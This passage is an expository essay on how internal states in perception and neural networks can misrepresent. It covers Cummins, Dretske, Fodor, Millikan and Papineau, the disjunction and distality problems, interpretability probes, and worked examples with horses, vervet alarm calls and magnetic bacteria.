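# Misrepresentation in perception and in neural networks: how internal states can be wrong

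## What it means for an internal state to be wrong

Misrepresentation occurs when an internal state of a person, animal or machine stands for something but does not match it. Philosophers and cognitive scientists apply the idea to beliefs, memories and perceptions, and AI researchers apply it to the internal states of neural networks. It is hard to explain how such a state can be wrong, because it is also a physical event with physical causes, and most physical events, such as landslides, are neither right nor wrong.

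The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives an example that illustrates most of the problem. Someone on a street glimpses crumpled paper blowing in the wind and sees it as a cat slinking along. Light from the paper enters the eye and sets off activity in the brain, just as light from a cat would. Yet the perception is inaccurate, and it takes some care to say which part of this process went wrong.

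### Vehicle, content and target

The *vehicle* is whatever physically does the representing, such as a pattern of neural firing in the walker's brain. Its *content* is what it represents as being so, or the class of things it applies to, which in this example is cats. The *target* is the thing the walker's visual system applies the representation to, which is the paper. Misrepresentation is a mismatch between content and target, so the vehicle alone, described in terms of cells and voltages, contains no mistake. A representation is accurate if its target belongs to the class of things it applies to, and inaccurate if it does not. The walker's representation is inaccurate because crumpled paper is not a cat.

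Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, explains what a target is with a chess program that stores each board position as an eight-by-eight grid. At one point in its search, the program needs a grid for the position that would follow a certain series of moves, but it builds one for a different position. That position happens to be a stalemate, so the program rejects the king move it is considering. The grid represents the stalemate position perfectly, and it is an error only because it is supposed to represent the position after those moves at that step.

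From this Cummins concludes that whatever fixes a representation's content must be independent of whatever fixes its target. "Error lives in the gap between target and content," he writes. If the paper gave the walker's state the content *paper* simply by being the target, the state would be accurate. It would also be accurate if the content *cat* picked out the target, because the walker could then apply the state only to cats.

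In ordinary language, we mark the same gap with the words "of" and "as". Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A photograph of a black horse, taken from far away, in bad light and out of focus, may show only a blurry spot. It is still a picture *of* a black horse, but it does not show the animal *as* a black horse. In these terms, the walker has a representation *of* some paper *as* a cat.

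### Three questions about any representation

It is one thing to describe the walker's error in this way and another to explain what makes the description true. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry separates three questions:

- **Status:** why does this pattern of neural firing count as a representation at all, when most events in the body do not?
- **Target:** why was it aimed at the paper, and not at the lamp post or the wind?
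- **Content:** why does it apply to cats, and not to small pale moving things in general?

Philosophers disagree about what gives a state the status of a representation. For Dretske, a representational system is anything whose function is to indicate how things stand with something else, and he counts a doorbell, which indicates whether someone is pressing the button. Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, thinks this sort of standard is far too permissive. On his view, a structure that responds faithfully to a stimulus and then influences other structures is only a relay, and a theorist who calls it a representation must explain how it serves as one. This matters for misrepresentation because a relay that trips at the wrong moment has malfunctioned, but if it represents nothing, it has not misrepresented anything. Ramsey therefore treats a state's status as a separate question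 from its content. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, does not separate the two questions and looks for a single account that would answer both.

The target question has had the least attention. The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) lists only status and content, even though Cummins blames the neglect of targets for the trouble theories of representation have had with error. On his account, a representation's target depends on the job of the mechanism that produces it. If the job of a simple visual system is to represent the sizes, shapes and distances of nearby objects, then its target is the current layout of the surroundings, whatever that is. The walker's target includes the paper because the paper is what lies in that part of the street.

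### Illusions, hallucinations, mistakes and false reports

Several different failures go under the name of error, and the street scene can be varied to produce each of them.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines an *illusion* as a case in which a person perceives a physical object but its appearance misleads. Soteriou, in *The Disjunctive Theory of Perception*, gives the example of a green object that looks red. The paper that looks like a cat is also an illusion under this broad definition. Psychologists more often use the word for appearances that recur under the same conditions and persist even after people learn they are wrong. For example, the moon looks larger near the horizon than overhead, even to people who know that it is not.

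A *hallucination* has no such object. If the street were bare and a feverish walker still saw a cat, there would be no paper for the experience to be about. On Cummins's account, the experience can still be a mismatch, because its target is the layout of the street, which contains no cat.

The original case is best described as a *one-off mistake*. Dretske gives a similar example, in which someone mistakes a bush beside a path for a crouching animal and flees. This kind of mistake comes from a glimpse, a bad angle or poor light, and a second look usually corrects it.

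A *false report* can occur even when perception is accurate. A walker who recognized a piece of paper might tell a companion that a cat ran past, through a slip of the tongue or as a joke. Reports about one's own states can fail in the same way. Someone who mistook the paper for a cat and jumped may later say, sincerely, that it looked like paper from the start. That statement is false, but it is about the earlier perception rather than the street, so checking the street would not reveal the error.

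Errors also differ in whether the system could have avoided them. In *More about Error*, a later chapter of the same book, Cummins calls an error *forced* when the available scheme of representation cannot represent something correctly. The Fahrenheit scale, for example, cannot represent ratios of temperature, so 80 degrees is not twice as hot as 40. A visual system with representations for cats and dogs but none for litter would have to misrepresent the paper, even in good light. An error may also recur in the same way every time, which Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, calls reliable misrepresentation.

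### Derived and original content

A thermometer hanging in direct sun reads 35 degrees while the air around it is at 22. The thermometer is working normally, since its liquid has expanded as much as it should at the bulb's temperature. The reading is wrong because people hung the thermometer there to measure the temperature of the air. Someone who wanted to know the temperature of the bulb could accept the same reading as correct.

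The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives a similar example, a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin called Trudy. The photograph resembles both women equally, so resemblance cannot make it a picture of Judy. It is a picture of Judy because she played the right part in causing it, and that causal relation cannot be mistaken. If somebody pastes the photograph into Trudy's passport, the error lies in how they use it.

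Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, uses a vending machine to argue that whether a state is a mistake depends on what the device is used for. A US quarter puts the machine's coin detector into a physical state that Dennett calls Q. Certain worthless slugs also put it into Q, by physical law just as quarters do. Only the shared intentions of the machine's designers, owners and users make it a quarter-detector that makes mistakes about slugs, rather than a quarter-or-slug-detector that is correct about both. Dennett then imagines the machine in Panama, which issued quarter-balboas between 1966 and 1984 that were struck from the same stock as US quarters. Standard vending machines cannot distinguish the two coins. Once a Panamanian owner adopts the machine to take balboas, its mechanism and responses stay the same, but Q is now correct when a quarter-balboa causes it and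 mistaken when a US quarter does.

Philosophers call content *derived* when a thing has it only because somebody uses or interprets the thing in a certain way. Traffic signs, the percent symbol and encyclopedias have derived content. A state with *original* (or underived) content would have it without depending on anyone's use or interpretation, so the state could be wrong by the system's own standard.

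The main argument that some content must be original is that denying it leads to a regress. The philosopher John Haugeland, whom Cummins quotes in his 1989 chapter *Mental Representation and Meaning*, notes that the word "horse" means a kind of animal because English speakers mean that by it. If thoughts got their meaning in the same way, the meaning of thoughts would come from the meaning of thoughts. Cummins finds it implausible that users inside the head could stop the regress, with one part of the brain using a signal to inform another, because nothing suggests that parts of a brain have intentions and beliefs, and those would also need explaining. Shea adds another reason, which is that people use misrepresentation to explain failure, as when someone stumbles because they misperceived the ground. The walker who swerves to avoid the "cat" does so whether or not anyone interprets the swerve.

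Dennett rejects the distinction. He holds that human beings are elaborate coin detectors and that the same pragmatic rules of interpretation apply to both. If a person moves to a planet whose "horses" belong to another species, there need be no deeper fact about whether the next sighting is a false perception of a horse or a true perception of the other animal. He thinks the problem of error arises only for those who believe in original content. Dennett disputes how determinate content is, but he still needs a standard for error. Following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, he sorts the detector's responses into correct and mistaken ones by asking what its owners selected it to detect. A comparable standard for a brain would have to come from something other than owners, and biological function is the leading candidate.

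### Neural networks, probes and AUC

Artificial neural networks make the question newly pressing, because researchers can read every internal state exactly and still disagree about what it represents. A network is a long calculation arranged in layers. An image classifier takes as input a list of numbers for the brightness and colour of each pixel. Each unit in the first layer multiplies those numbers by its own set of weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing any negative total with zero. With inputs 2 and 1, a unit with weights 1 and 1 gives 3. A unit with weights 0.5 and −3 totals −2, so it gives 0. The resulting list, (3, 0), is the layer's *activation*, and the next layer takes it as input. The last layer produces the answer, for example a score for "cat". The activations are the natural candidates for vehicles.

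A network's weights start out random, and a training program adjusts them to reduce error. The program computes a penalty, called the loss, for the difference between the network's output and the desired output. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many examples. For an image classifier, people usually supply the desired outputs as labels.

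For a language model, the training text itself supplies the correct answers. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the word that actually came next. If the text is "the wind blew the crumpled" and the next word is "paper", a model that gave "paper" a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3, and one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of about 0.7. Developers usually then train the model further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks.

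To find out what information a layer's activations carry, researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and leaves the network unchanged. For example, they run the network on many photographs, record the layer's activations, label each photograph "cat" or "no cat", and fit a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups. They then test the probe on new photographs.

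A common measure of success is the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. If three photographs with cats score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three without cats score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine ways to pair a cat photograph with a non-cat one. The cat photograph scores higher in eight of these pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

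In the one pair ranked in the wrong order, a real cat scores 0.4 and a non-cat scores 0.6. Suppose the non-cat is a photograph of crumpled paper. The network may have represented the paper as a cat, or it may equally have accurately represented a small, pale, rumpled shape, and the probe treated that state as a sign of cats. The AUC is the same in both cases because it measures only how well the scores agree with the labels that researchers chose.

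*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp Part I*, an online dialogue about interpretability (the study of what goes on inside networks), raises this difficulty. One speaker says that when a classifier labels a raccoon as a cat, people call it a misrepresentation because they already assume that only real cats should count. A language model that writes "the earth is flat" is wrong in the way an encyclopedia can be wrong, through how readers interpret the text. It may still have done well at its own task of predicting the next word. The other speaker notes that most methods in the field search for activations that correlate with a feature of the input. Such a search has trouble with an activation that stands for horses but sometimes occurs in error, because correlation alone can't distinguish it from an activation that stands for horses and a few other things.

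### The same laws on both occasions

The trouble with correlation stems from a difference between two ways one thing can be a sign of another. Smoke in a forest indicates fire. If there is no fire, the smoke did not indicate one, so indication cannot be false. Adams and Maher, in an essay for a volume on Haugeland's work, open with a similar contrast between recognising a thing and merely responding to it. It is possible to misrecognise a thing, but a response is just a response to whatever is there.

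When the walker mistook wind-blown paper for a cat, light from the paper stimulated the retina and neurons fired, following the same physical laws that would have applied to a real cat. Later processing doesn't reveal the error either. Shea describes cells in a rat's hippocampus, a region of the brain, whose firing represents the animal's location. If the firing is wrong, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses its food, yet the later steps of processing run exactly as they would if the firing were right. Someone could even claim that the walker made no error, because the state meant *cat or wind-blown paper* and was therefore true. The causal story of that one glimpse can't rule out this reading, a difficulty known as the disjunction problem. If the walker was wrong, something other than the state's cause must determine what counts as correct.

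## How information links a state to its causes

We cannot tell from a single glimpse whether the walker's state meant *cat* or *cat or wind-blown paper*. Causal theorists reply that content depends on what causes states of that type in general, so one odd cause need not count. It is difficult to say which causes do count without already assuming what the state means. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) requires a theory to state when one thing represents another without using words such as "means", "true" or "intends", which already presuppose representation.

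### The crude causal theory

Fodor calls the simplest proposal the *crude causal theory*. In the theory's strict form, a state means *horse* if it is a law of nature that all horses, and only horses, cause it. Cummins (1989), in *Covariance II*, explains why the theory needs both conditions. Without "only", anything else that caused the state could equally be its content, and without "all", the state might mean just the horses that cause it, such as the brown ones.

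Real perceivers fall short on both counts. Suppose someone at a field gate at dusk sees 60 horses and 40 cows, one at a time, and a certain state of their visual system behaves as follows:

| | State fires | State silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Cows | 4 | 36 | 40 |

Most people would say that the state means *horse*, that it missed three horses, and that it was wrong about four cows. The crude causal theory does not allow this description, because some cows at dusk also cause the state. Fodor traces the problem to the fact that only what actually happens can cause anything. If a state is true whenever the thing that caused it was present, then the state was true when it occurred, because its cause was present.

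### Information that cannot be false

In Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a signal carries the information that an animal is a horse only if the probability that it is a horse, given the signal, is 1. Such a signal also carries the information that the animal is a mammal, so Dretske takes a state's content to be the most specific information it carries.

Like indication, information in this sense cannot be false. If the signal ever occurs without a horse, the probability of a horse given the signal is below 1, so the signal does not carry the information that a horse is present, even when one is. Correlations can be stronger or weaker, but Fodor remarks that it makes no sense to speak of a miscorrelation.

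At the gate, the state fired 61 times, 57 of them at horses, so the probability of a horse given firing is 57/61, or about 0.93. Dretske requires a probability of 1, so the state never carried the information that a horse was present, even on those 57 occasions. The probability of "horse or cow at dusk" given firing is 61/61, or 1. Dretske also requires that the signal raise the probability to 1 from a lower value, which it does if the person sometimes looked over the gate at an empty field and the state did not fire.

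*Mutual information* is a less demanding measure because it does not require certainty. It is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With 60 horses and 40 cows, there are 0.97 bits of uncertainty about which kind of animal comes next. Once an observer knows whether the state fired, an average of 0.37 bits remains, so the state carries about 0.6 bits of information about the kind of animal.

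A second person's state might fire exactly when the first person's does not, at 3 horses and 36 cows. An observer could tell horses from cows just as well from this state, and the mutual information is again 0.6 bits. Yet if both states mean *horse*, the first is wrong in 4 of its 61 firings and the second in 36 of its 39. Swapping the labels "horse" and "cow" would not change the mutual information either. It measures how well an observer could predict the animal from the state, but does not determine which pairing of state and animal is correct.

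### The disjunction problem

The disjunction problem arises in the gate example because all 61 firings are accurate if the state means *horse or cow at dusk*. Fodor's general argument supposes that horses cause a state and that something else occasionally causes it too. Given the state, *horse or that other thing* is more probable than either alone. If the best correlation determines content, the state therefore means *horse or that other thing*. A critic can explain away any alleged error in the same way, by adding its cause to the content.

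Causal theories of content have to explain more than error. Someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" may think of a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out that this person has made no mistake, but that a causal theorist still has to explain why the thought is about dogs and not about questions.

One response is to rule out disjunctive contents. *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* (Aizawa, 1994) examines the philosopher Dan Lloyd's theory that a state represents the event that is most probable given the state, provided that event is natural. Giving birth is a natural event, but giving birth and withdrawing $10,000 from a bank is not. Robert Rupert's theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers only terms for natural kinds, such as species. On this theory, a state means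 the kind that sets it off most efficiently. If horses set it off 95 per cent of the time and cows 10 per cent, the state means *horse*.

These restrictions help less than they seem to, because a rival content can be stated without the word "or". Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, discuss a frog that snaps at both flies and beebees, which are small metal pellets. The thought "fly or beebee" sounds absurd for a frog that cannot tell the two apart, but "small dark object" raises the same difficulty. At the gate, the rival might be *large animal with a horse-like outline*. Rupert can exclude this content because such outlines are not a natural kind, but only by limiting the theory to natural kinds from the start. Even with that limit, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a counterexample. The question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may make a child think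 of pigs more reliably than real pigs do, and if questions form a natural kind, the child's word "pig" would mean the question.

### Dretske's learning period

Dretske's own solution was to separate learning from later use. While someone is learning to recognise horses, a teacher makes sure the signals are good enough by showing the animals close up and in daylight. During this period the learner's internal state occurs only when a horse is present, so it acquires the content *horse*. After training, a cow at dusk may trigger the state, which is then false because its content is already fixed.

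Fodor calls this move "ingenious but hopeless". He sees no principled way to say when learning stops and use begins, and the proposal doesn't cover innate representations, which can presumably also be false. Cummins adds that people seem to learn to identify things without ever doing it perfectly, so there may be no learning periods of the kind the proposal requires.

Fodor's main objection is that a cow at dusk, which sets off the state after training, would presumably have set it off during training too, had one appeared. The teacher happened to show only horses, but the trainee had acquired a state that responds to horses *or* cows at dusk. Dretske cannot easily dismiss this case as hypothetical, because he relies on such cases himself. He considers a learner on a planet that has both water and a different liquid that resembles it. The learner meets only one of them, but on Dretske's view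 the learner's concept covers both.

Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the response to the cow. But this makes the content depend on what the teacher intended the trainee to learn, and a theory of content was supposed to explain intentions. Roche and Sober disagree with Fodor. They think Dretske anticipated the disjunction problem and that his theory escapes it. Even so, if content depends on the responses a learner is disposed to make, as it does in the example of the two liquids, a well-run training period does not exclude the cow from the content.

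Another way to privilege some causes is to count only those that operate under normal conditions, such as good light. First, even if the state means *horse* in daylight, it might not mean *horse* at dusk, when its causes differ. Second, it is unclear what makes some conditions normal. Fodor gives the example of a coin in a pocket, whose diameter varies with either air temperature or body temperature when the other stays fixed. People's purposes determine what a thermometer measures, but nothing about the coin makes one of these temperatures what it represents and the other a background condition.

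### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor proposed a solution of his own that needs neither teachers nor normal conditions. The idea is that mistakes depend on correct responses in a way that correct responses do not depend on mistakes. A cow at dusk sets off the state only because it looks like a horse and horses set it off. For the state to mean *horse*, one of these statements must be true and the other false:

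1. If horses did not set off the state, cows at dusk would not set it off either. (True)
2. If cows at dusk did not set off the state, horses would not set it off either. (False)

The second is false because the person could learn to tell cows from horses in poor light and would still recognise horses. If the state meant *horse or cow at dusk*, neither link would depend on the other.

One link must depend on the other at a single time, regardless of how the two links arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why with Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation does not mean *food*.

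Cummins objects that the two statements come out as required only if one reads them in different ways. In his example shrews set off a state that means *mouse*, and the argument carries over to the gate. Horses produce a horsey look, and the look sets off the state. Cows at dusk produce the same look. There are therefore two kinds of link to break:

- **Between the look and the state.** Neither animal then sets off the state, so statement 1 is true, but statement 2 is true as well.
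- **Between an animal and the look.** If cows stop looking horsey, horses still set off the state, so statement 2 is false. But if horses stop looking horsey, perhaps because of a disfiguring disease, cows at dusk still set it off, so statement 1 is false too.

To get the right answer, Fodor has to break the first kind of link for statement 1 and the second kind for statement 2. Cummins admits he has no conclusive argument against this, but he doubts that such a carefully arranged pair of conditionals explains why the state means *horse*.

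A further difficulty is that horses set off the state only through the horsey look, while the look would set it off even if horses no longer produced it. By Fodor's test, the look is the more basic cause, so the state should mean *horsey look*. Choosing between a distant cause and a nearer one in the same chain is called the *distality problem*.

Other objections concern causes that do not depend on horses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an electrode in the brain, which could trigger the state whatever horses do. It also mentions jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart. Anything that stopped one from triggering a person's "jade" state would have stopped the other, so the dependence ran both ways and the state could not mean either mineral.

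The most serious objection is that asymmetric dependence may be a result of content. Cows at dusk seem to set off the state only because horses do, apparently because the person takes the cow for a horse. The theory cannot assume this misidentification, since that is what it should explain. Without that assumption, it is unclear why one physical cause of a pattern of neural firing should depend on another. Fodor's conditionals may correctly describe how errors relate to accurate responses, but they do not explain why the errors count as errors.

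### Correlation without certainty

The disjunction problem depends partly on what "correlation" means. Roche and Sober (2019), in *Disjunction and Distality*, note that Fodor uses it to mean high conditional probability. By that measure, a wider content always correlates with a state at least as strongly as a narrower one. In statistics, a state is positively correlated with a condition when the state raises the condition's probability. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, argue that error is plainly possible if a state means whatever it is positively correlated with. A state can raise the probability of a horse without raising it to 1, so it can occur when there is no horse.

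Among the 100 animals at the gate, this gives the ordinary answer that the state means *horse* and four of its firings are errors. Firing raises the probability of a horse from 0.60 to 0.93 and lowers that of a cow from 0.40 to 0.07. It does not raise the probability of "horse or cow at dusk", which was already 1.

The answer changes, however, if the count also includes 900 glimpses of an empty field, during which the state stayed silent:

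| Possible content | Probability among 100 animals | Probability among 1,000 glimpses | Probability given firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Cow at dusk | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Horse or cow at dusk | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |

Over 1,000 glimpses, firing raises all three probabilities, so the state would have all three contents. Choosing the content whose probability rises most does not help, because "horse or cow at dusk" rises by 0.90 and "horse" by 0.87. Among the 100 animals alone, "horse" would have risen most. The animals and the person's responses to them are the same in both cases, so it is hard to believe that the number of empty glimpses decides whether the person misperceived four cows.

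Measures of information depend on stable statistics of this kind. Information theory treats a source as *ergodic*, which means roughly that one long run of the source reveals its true frequencies. Isaac (2018) suggests that violations of this assumption could provide a new way to explain misrepresentation.

Roche and Sober examined eight purely probabilistic theories and 240 combinations of them. They asked whether each theory could ever select *horse* over a disjunction, and whether it could ever do so over a nearer or more distant cause. Some theories passed one test, but none passed both.

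The gate example shows why a nearer cause is hard to exclude. Suppose that a certain image forms on the retina only for those 57 horses and 4 cows, and that it always sets off the state. The state then has a probability of 1 given the image, but only 0.95 given a horse. Horses affect the state only through the image, so they cannot be the more reliable trigger. If a theory instead selects whatever is most probable given the state, the horse can sometimes rank above the image, but the disjunction "horse or cow" always ranks above the horse.

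Roche and Sober found one formula, based on the squares of the probabilities, that passes both tests. They don't recommend it, since there is no evident reason to square the probabilities. The formula also fails a harder version of the disjunction problem, in which both kinds of animal make firing more likely, as they do over the 1,000 glimpses.

Roche and Sober use two frogs to explain why an organism would have a state with the riskier content. The first only ever judges "fly or beebee", is never wrong, and swallows both. The second tries to distinguish them and often fails, but it leaves some beebees alone. Suppose beebees are five times as common as flies, swallowing a beebee loses a frog 80 units, and eating a fly gains it 2. The second frog does better on average even if it mistakes nine flies in ten for beebees and nine beebees in ten for flies. This is a good reason to expect some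 organisms to have false beliefs. But it assumes that the second frog's states mean *fly* and *beebee*, so it does not explain what gives them those contents.

### Equal information, unequal accuracy

The review *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares two people looking at the world, one of whom wears prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. At first, the wearer reaches left for objects that are on the right. The wearer's visual system seems to misrepresent where things are, yet both people's internal states carry the same amount of information about what is in front of them.

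Suppose an object is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and two people reach for it, one of them wearing glasses that swap left and right. Each person has a state A that sends the hand left and a state B that sends it right. Without the glasses, A occurs when the object is on the left and B when it is on the right. With them, the reverse is true. Both people's states carry one bit about the object's position, the most possible here, but only the wearer reaches to the wrong side.

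The wearer's state A also meets Dretske's standard for carrying the information that the object is on the right. A is positively correlated with objects on the right, so it is accurate on the correlational theory too. A would count as an error again if the correlation included all the years before the glasses, when A occurred with objects on the left. But anyone who includes those years has to explain why they set the content and the last hour does not, which is the same problem that Dretske's learning period faced.

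Baker and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers use the word "representation". At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a heart rate represents excitement, and the activity inside a neural network represents the network's input. This level includes no standard for judging a state to be wrong.

At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals or be in a format that a later stage could use. The retina's output carries information about which object is in view, but the brain can't easily use that information without further processing. Researchers often test for a usable format with a simple probe.

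A system's internal states can be wrong relative to its goals. People often see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, responds the same way to outlets. At Level 1, its activity represents "face or outlet". At Level 2, if its task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet is a misrepresentation. But researchers choose how to describe the task, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that Level 2 offers no way to settle disagreements about it.

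At Level 3, the state must affect what the system does, which researchers usually test by intervening on the state. For example, electrical stimulation of the fusiform face area makes people see something like a face, and damage to the area impairs face recognition. A state misrepresents at this level when it leads the system to act as if something were so when it is not, as when a person tries to grasp an object that isn't there.

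The three levels serve different kinds of research, and Baker and colleagues do not treat the third as the correct one. But it lets them describe the prism case as *misuse*. The information about the object's position is present and usable, but the wearer's brain turns it into the wrong movement. The movement is wrong because the person was trying to grasp the object, and counts of how often state A accompanies left or right do not include that aim. Dretske later added a similar standard, based on what a state has the function of indicating.

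## How selection and learning set a standard of correctness

On Dretske's later theory, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. A state can therefore misrepresent by failing to perform its function, as a can opener fails when it slips off the can. *Teleosemantics* is the family of theories that try to explain how brain states get their functions from natural selection or learning, rather than from designers as can openers do.

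### Functions that a thing can fail to perform

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise with every beat. Biologists count pumping as its function and the noise as a side effect. Most teleosemanticists explain the difference historically. Animals still have hearts because pumping blood helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, while the noise did not help. Pumping is therefore the heart's *selected-effect function*.

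The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an influential definition that the philosopher Karen Neander gave in 1991. An item's function is to do whatever earlier items of its type did that met two conditions:

1. It contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors, meaning their success in passing on their genes, both directly and through relatives.
2. It caused natural selection to favour the genotype that produces the item.

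An effect can be useful without being a function in this sense. The sound of a heartbeat helps doctors diagnose disease, but that is not why animals have hearts.

Because the definition refers to ancestors, an individual item can have a function that it is unable to perform. If damage stops a man's pineal gland from secreting melatonin, that is still its function, because earlier pineal glands secreted melatonin and selection preserved them for it. If a gland's function were part of what it can do now, the damaged gland would have lost the function and could not fail at it. Saying that the gland is "supposed to" secrete melatonin describes this history and implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

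Some theorists count only recent selection when they assign functions, because a penguin's flipper is not a defective wing, even though the ancestors of penguins flew with their forelimbs. Selection need not work through genes. Dretske included functions that a state acquires when conditioning recruits it for some use, and the philosopher Justin Garson includes selection within the brain, which retains some neural structures and loses others. Training a language model might qualify for similar reasons. Shea also counts behaviour that has contributed to the individual's own survival.

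### Dretske's magnetic bacteria

In 1986 Dretske looked to ocean bacteria that live without oxygen for a natural example of a mistake. These bacteria contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the Northern Hemisphere the field lines slope down towards the north, so bacteria that follow them northward reach the oxygen-poor sediment on the sea floor. A person with a bar magnet can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, where they die.

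As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Dretske concluded that whether this is misrepresentation depends on how one describes the magnetosomes' function. Near the bar magnet, they are wrong if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but right if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, because the magnet has changed that direction. Magnetosomes led ancestral bacteria away from oxygen by lining them up with the field, so selection favoured both effects and the history supports both descriptions.

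This is the distality problem again, and adding another sense does not remove it. If the bacteria could also detect oxygen-free places by their dim light, their internal state might mean *magnetic north or reduced light*. Dretske's solution was to require learning. An animal that can keep learning new signs of the same thing has no fixed list of nearer causes for its state to represent, so the state must represent the thing itself.

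The philosopher Barry Loewer replied that learning stops at death, so the list is complete then after all. Fodor's objection that innate representations can also be false applies here as well. According to Texas Tech University's *How Do Predators Detect Their Prey*, frogs can catch moving flies as soon as they change from tadpoles, with no prior experience. By 1988 Dretske appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

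Real bacteria also vary more than the example suggests. *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) describes south-seeking bacteria in the Northern Hemisphere, where researchers had long seen magnetic bacteria swim north in response to high oxygen. On a selected-effect theory, whether the south-seeking bacteria are in error depends on what swimming south did for their ancestors, not on whether they match the textbook case.

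### Who uses the signal

Millikan separates the *producer* of a representation, the mechanism that generates it, from its *consumer*, the mechanism that responds to it. In the bacteria, the consumer is whatever propels them in the direction of the magnetosomes' alignment. It did its job in the past only when that direction led to less oxygen. Millikan remarks, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it makes no difference to the consumer whether the magnet points to magnetic north or to the North Star. On her theory, then, the bar magnet causes a real error.

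Millikan finds a state's content by looking at past occasions when its consumer did what it was selected for doing, and asking what the state had to correspond to for the consumer to succeed. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger and otherwise wasted energy, so a splash means there is danger at that place and time. The direction and length of a honeybee's dance vary with the direction and distance of nectar, so the dance has more detailed content and can be slightly wrong as well as completely wrong.

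Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives a similar rule in general form. Suppose a consumer whose biological purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a representation R with behaviour B. Then R represents the condition C that ensures B will bring about E. His example is the vervet monkey, which has separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys respond to a leopard call by running into the trees, to an eagle call by looking up, and to a snake call by looking down. If R is the leopard call, B is running into the trees and E is survival, then C is the presence of a leopard.

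### An alarm call that is false half the time

A call can have this content even if it is often false. Suppose that leopards are nearby on 10 per cent of occasions, and that monkeys give the leopard call on 90 per cent of those occasions and on 10 per cent of all others. Over 1,000 occasions, a leopard is nearby on 100, and the monkeys call on 90 of these and miss 10. They also call on 90 of the other 900 occasions, in response to things like rustling grass. Half of the 180 calls are therefore false.

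Suppose also that running up a tree lowers a monkey's fitness by one unit. Staying on the ground near a leopard lowers it by 50 units on average, because the leopard sometimes kills the monkey. The table compares the call with three alternatives. One is a stricter call, which monkeys give for only 60 per cent of leopards but on just 1 per cent of other occasions, so 87 per cent of calls are true.

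| What the monkey does | Times it flees | Leopards it fails to flee | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never flees | 0 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Always flees | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flees at the original call | 180 | 10 | 680 |
| Flees at the stricter call | 69 | 40 | 2,069 |

The original call is less reliable than the other, but the burden it places on the monkeys is about a third as large. Selection can therefore preserve a signal that is false half the time.

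The benefit comes entirely from the true calls. Each of the 90 flights from a real leopard saves 50 units and uses one, for a total gain of 4,410, while the 90 false alarms lose 90 units. Leopards explain why monkeys still make and obey the call, so on Papineau's rule it means *leopard*. He makes the same argument about eagle calls, using an imagined case in which clouds and aeroplanes set off most of them. He compares the calls to sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs even though nearly all of them die without doing so.

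This also explains why the call does not mean *leopard or rustling grass*. All 180 calls would be true on that reading, but running from grass never helped a monkey, so grass does not help explain why the call survived. Papineau's rule also excludes *there may be a leopard*, which would make every call true too. That content is too weak, because the mere chance of a leopard does not ensure that running up a tree will save a monkey from anything.

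A false representation can also lead to successful behaviour by luck. Papineau imagines a thirsty monkey that sets off for a dried-up stream and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets its water, but its belief is still false and has not fulfilled its own function, which was to direct the monkey to water in the stream.

### What toads and frogs snap at

Vervets signal to each other with calls, and a caller's mistake is easy to recognise. Experiments on toads and frogs raise the same issue for signals inside a single animal, whose meaning is harder to establish. doc.surf's *Vision in toads* describes how the neuroethologist Jörg-Peter Ewert put a toad in a small glass cylinder and moved a strip of cardboard around the outside. He used the speed at which the toad turned to follow the strip as a measure of its attempts to catch prey.

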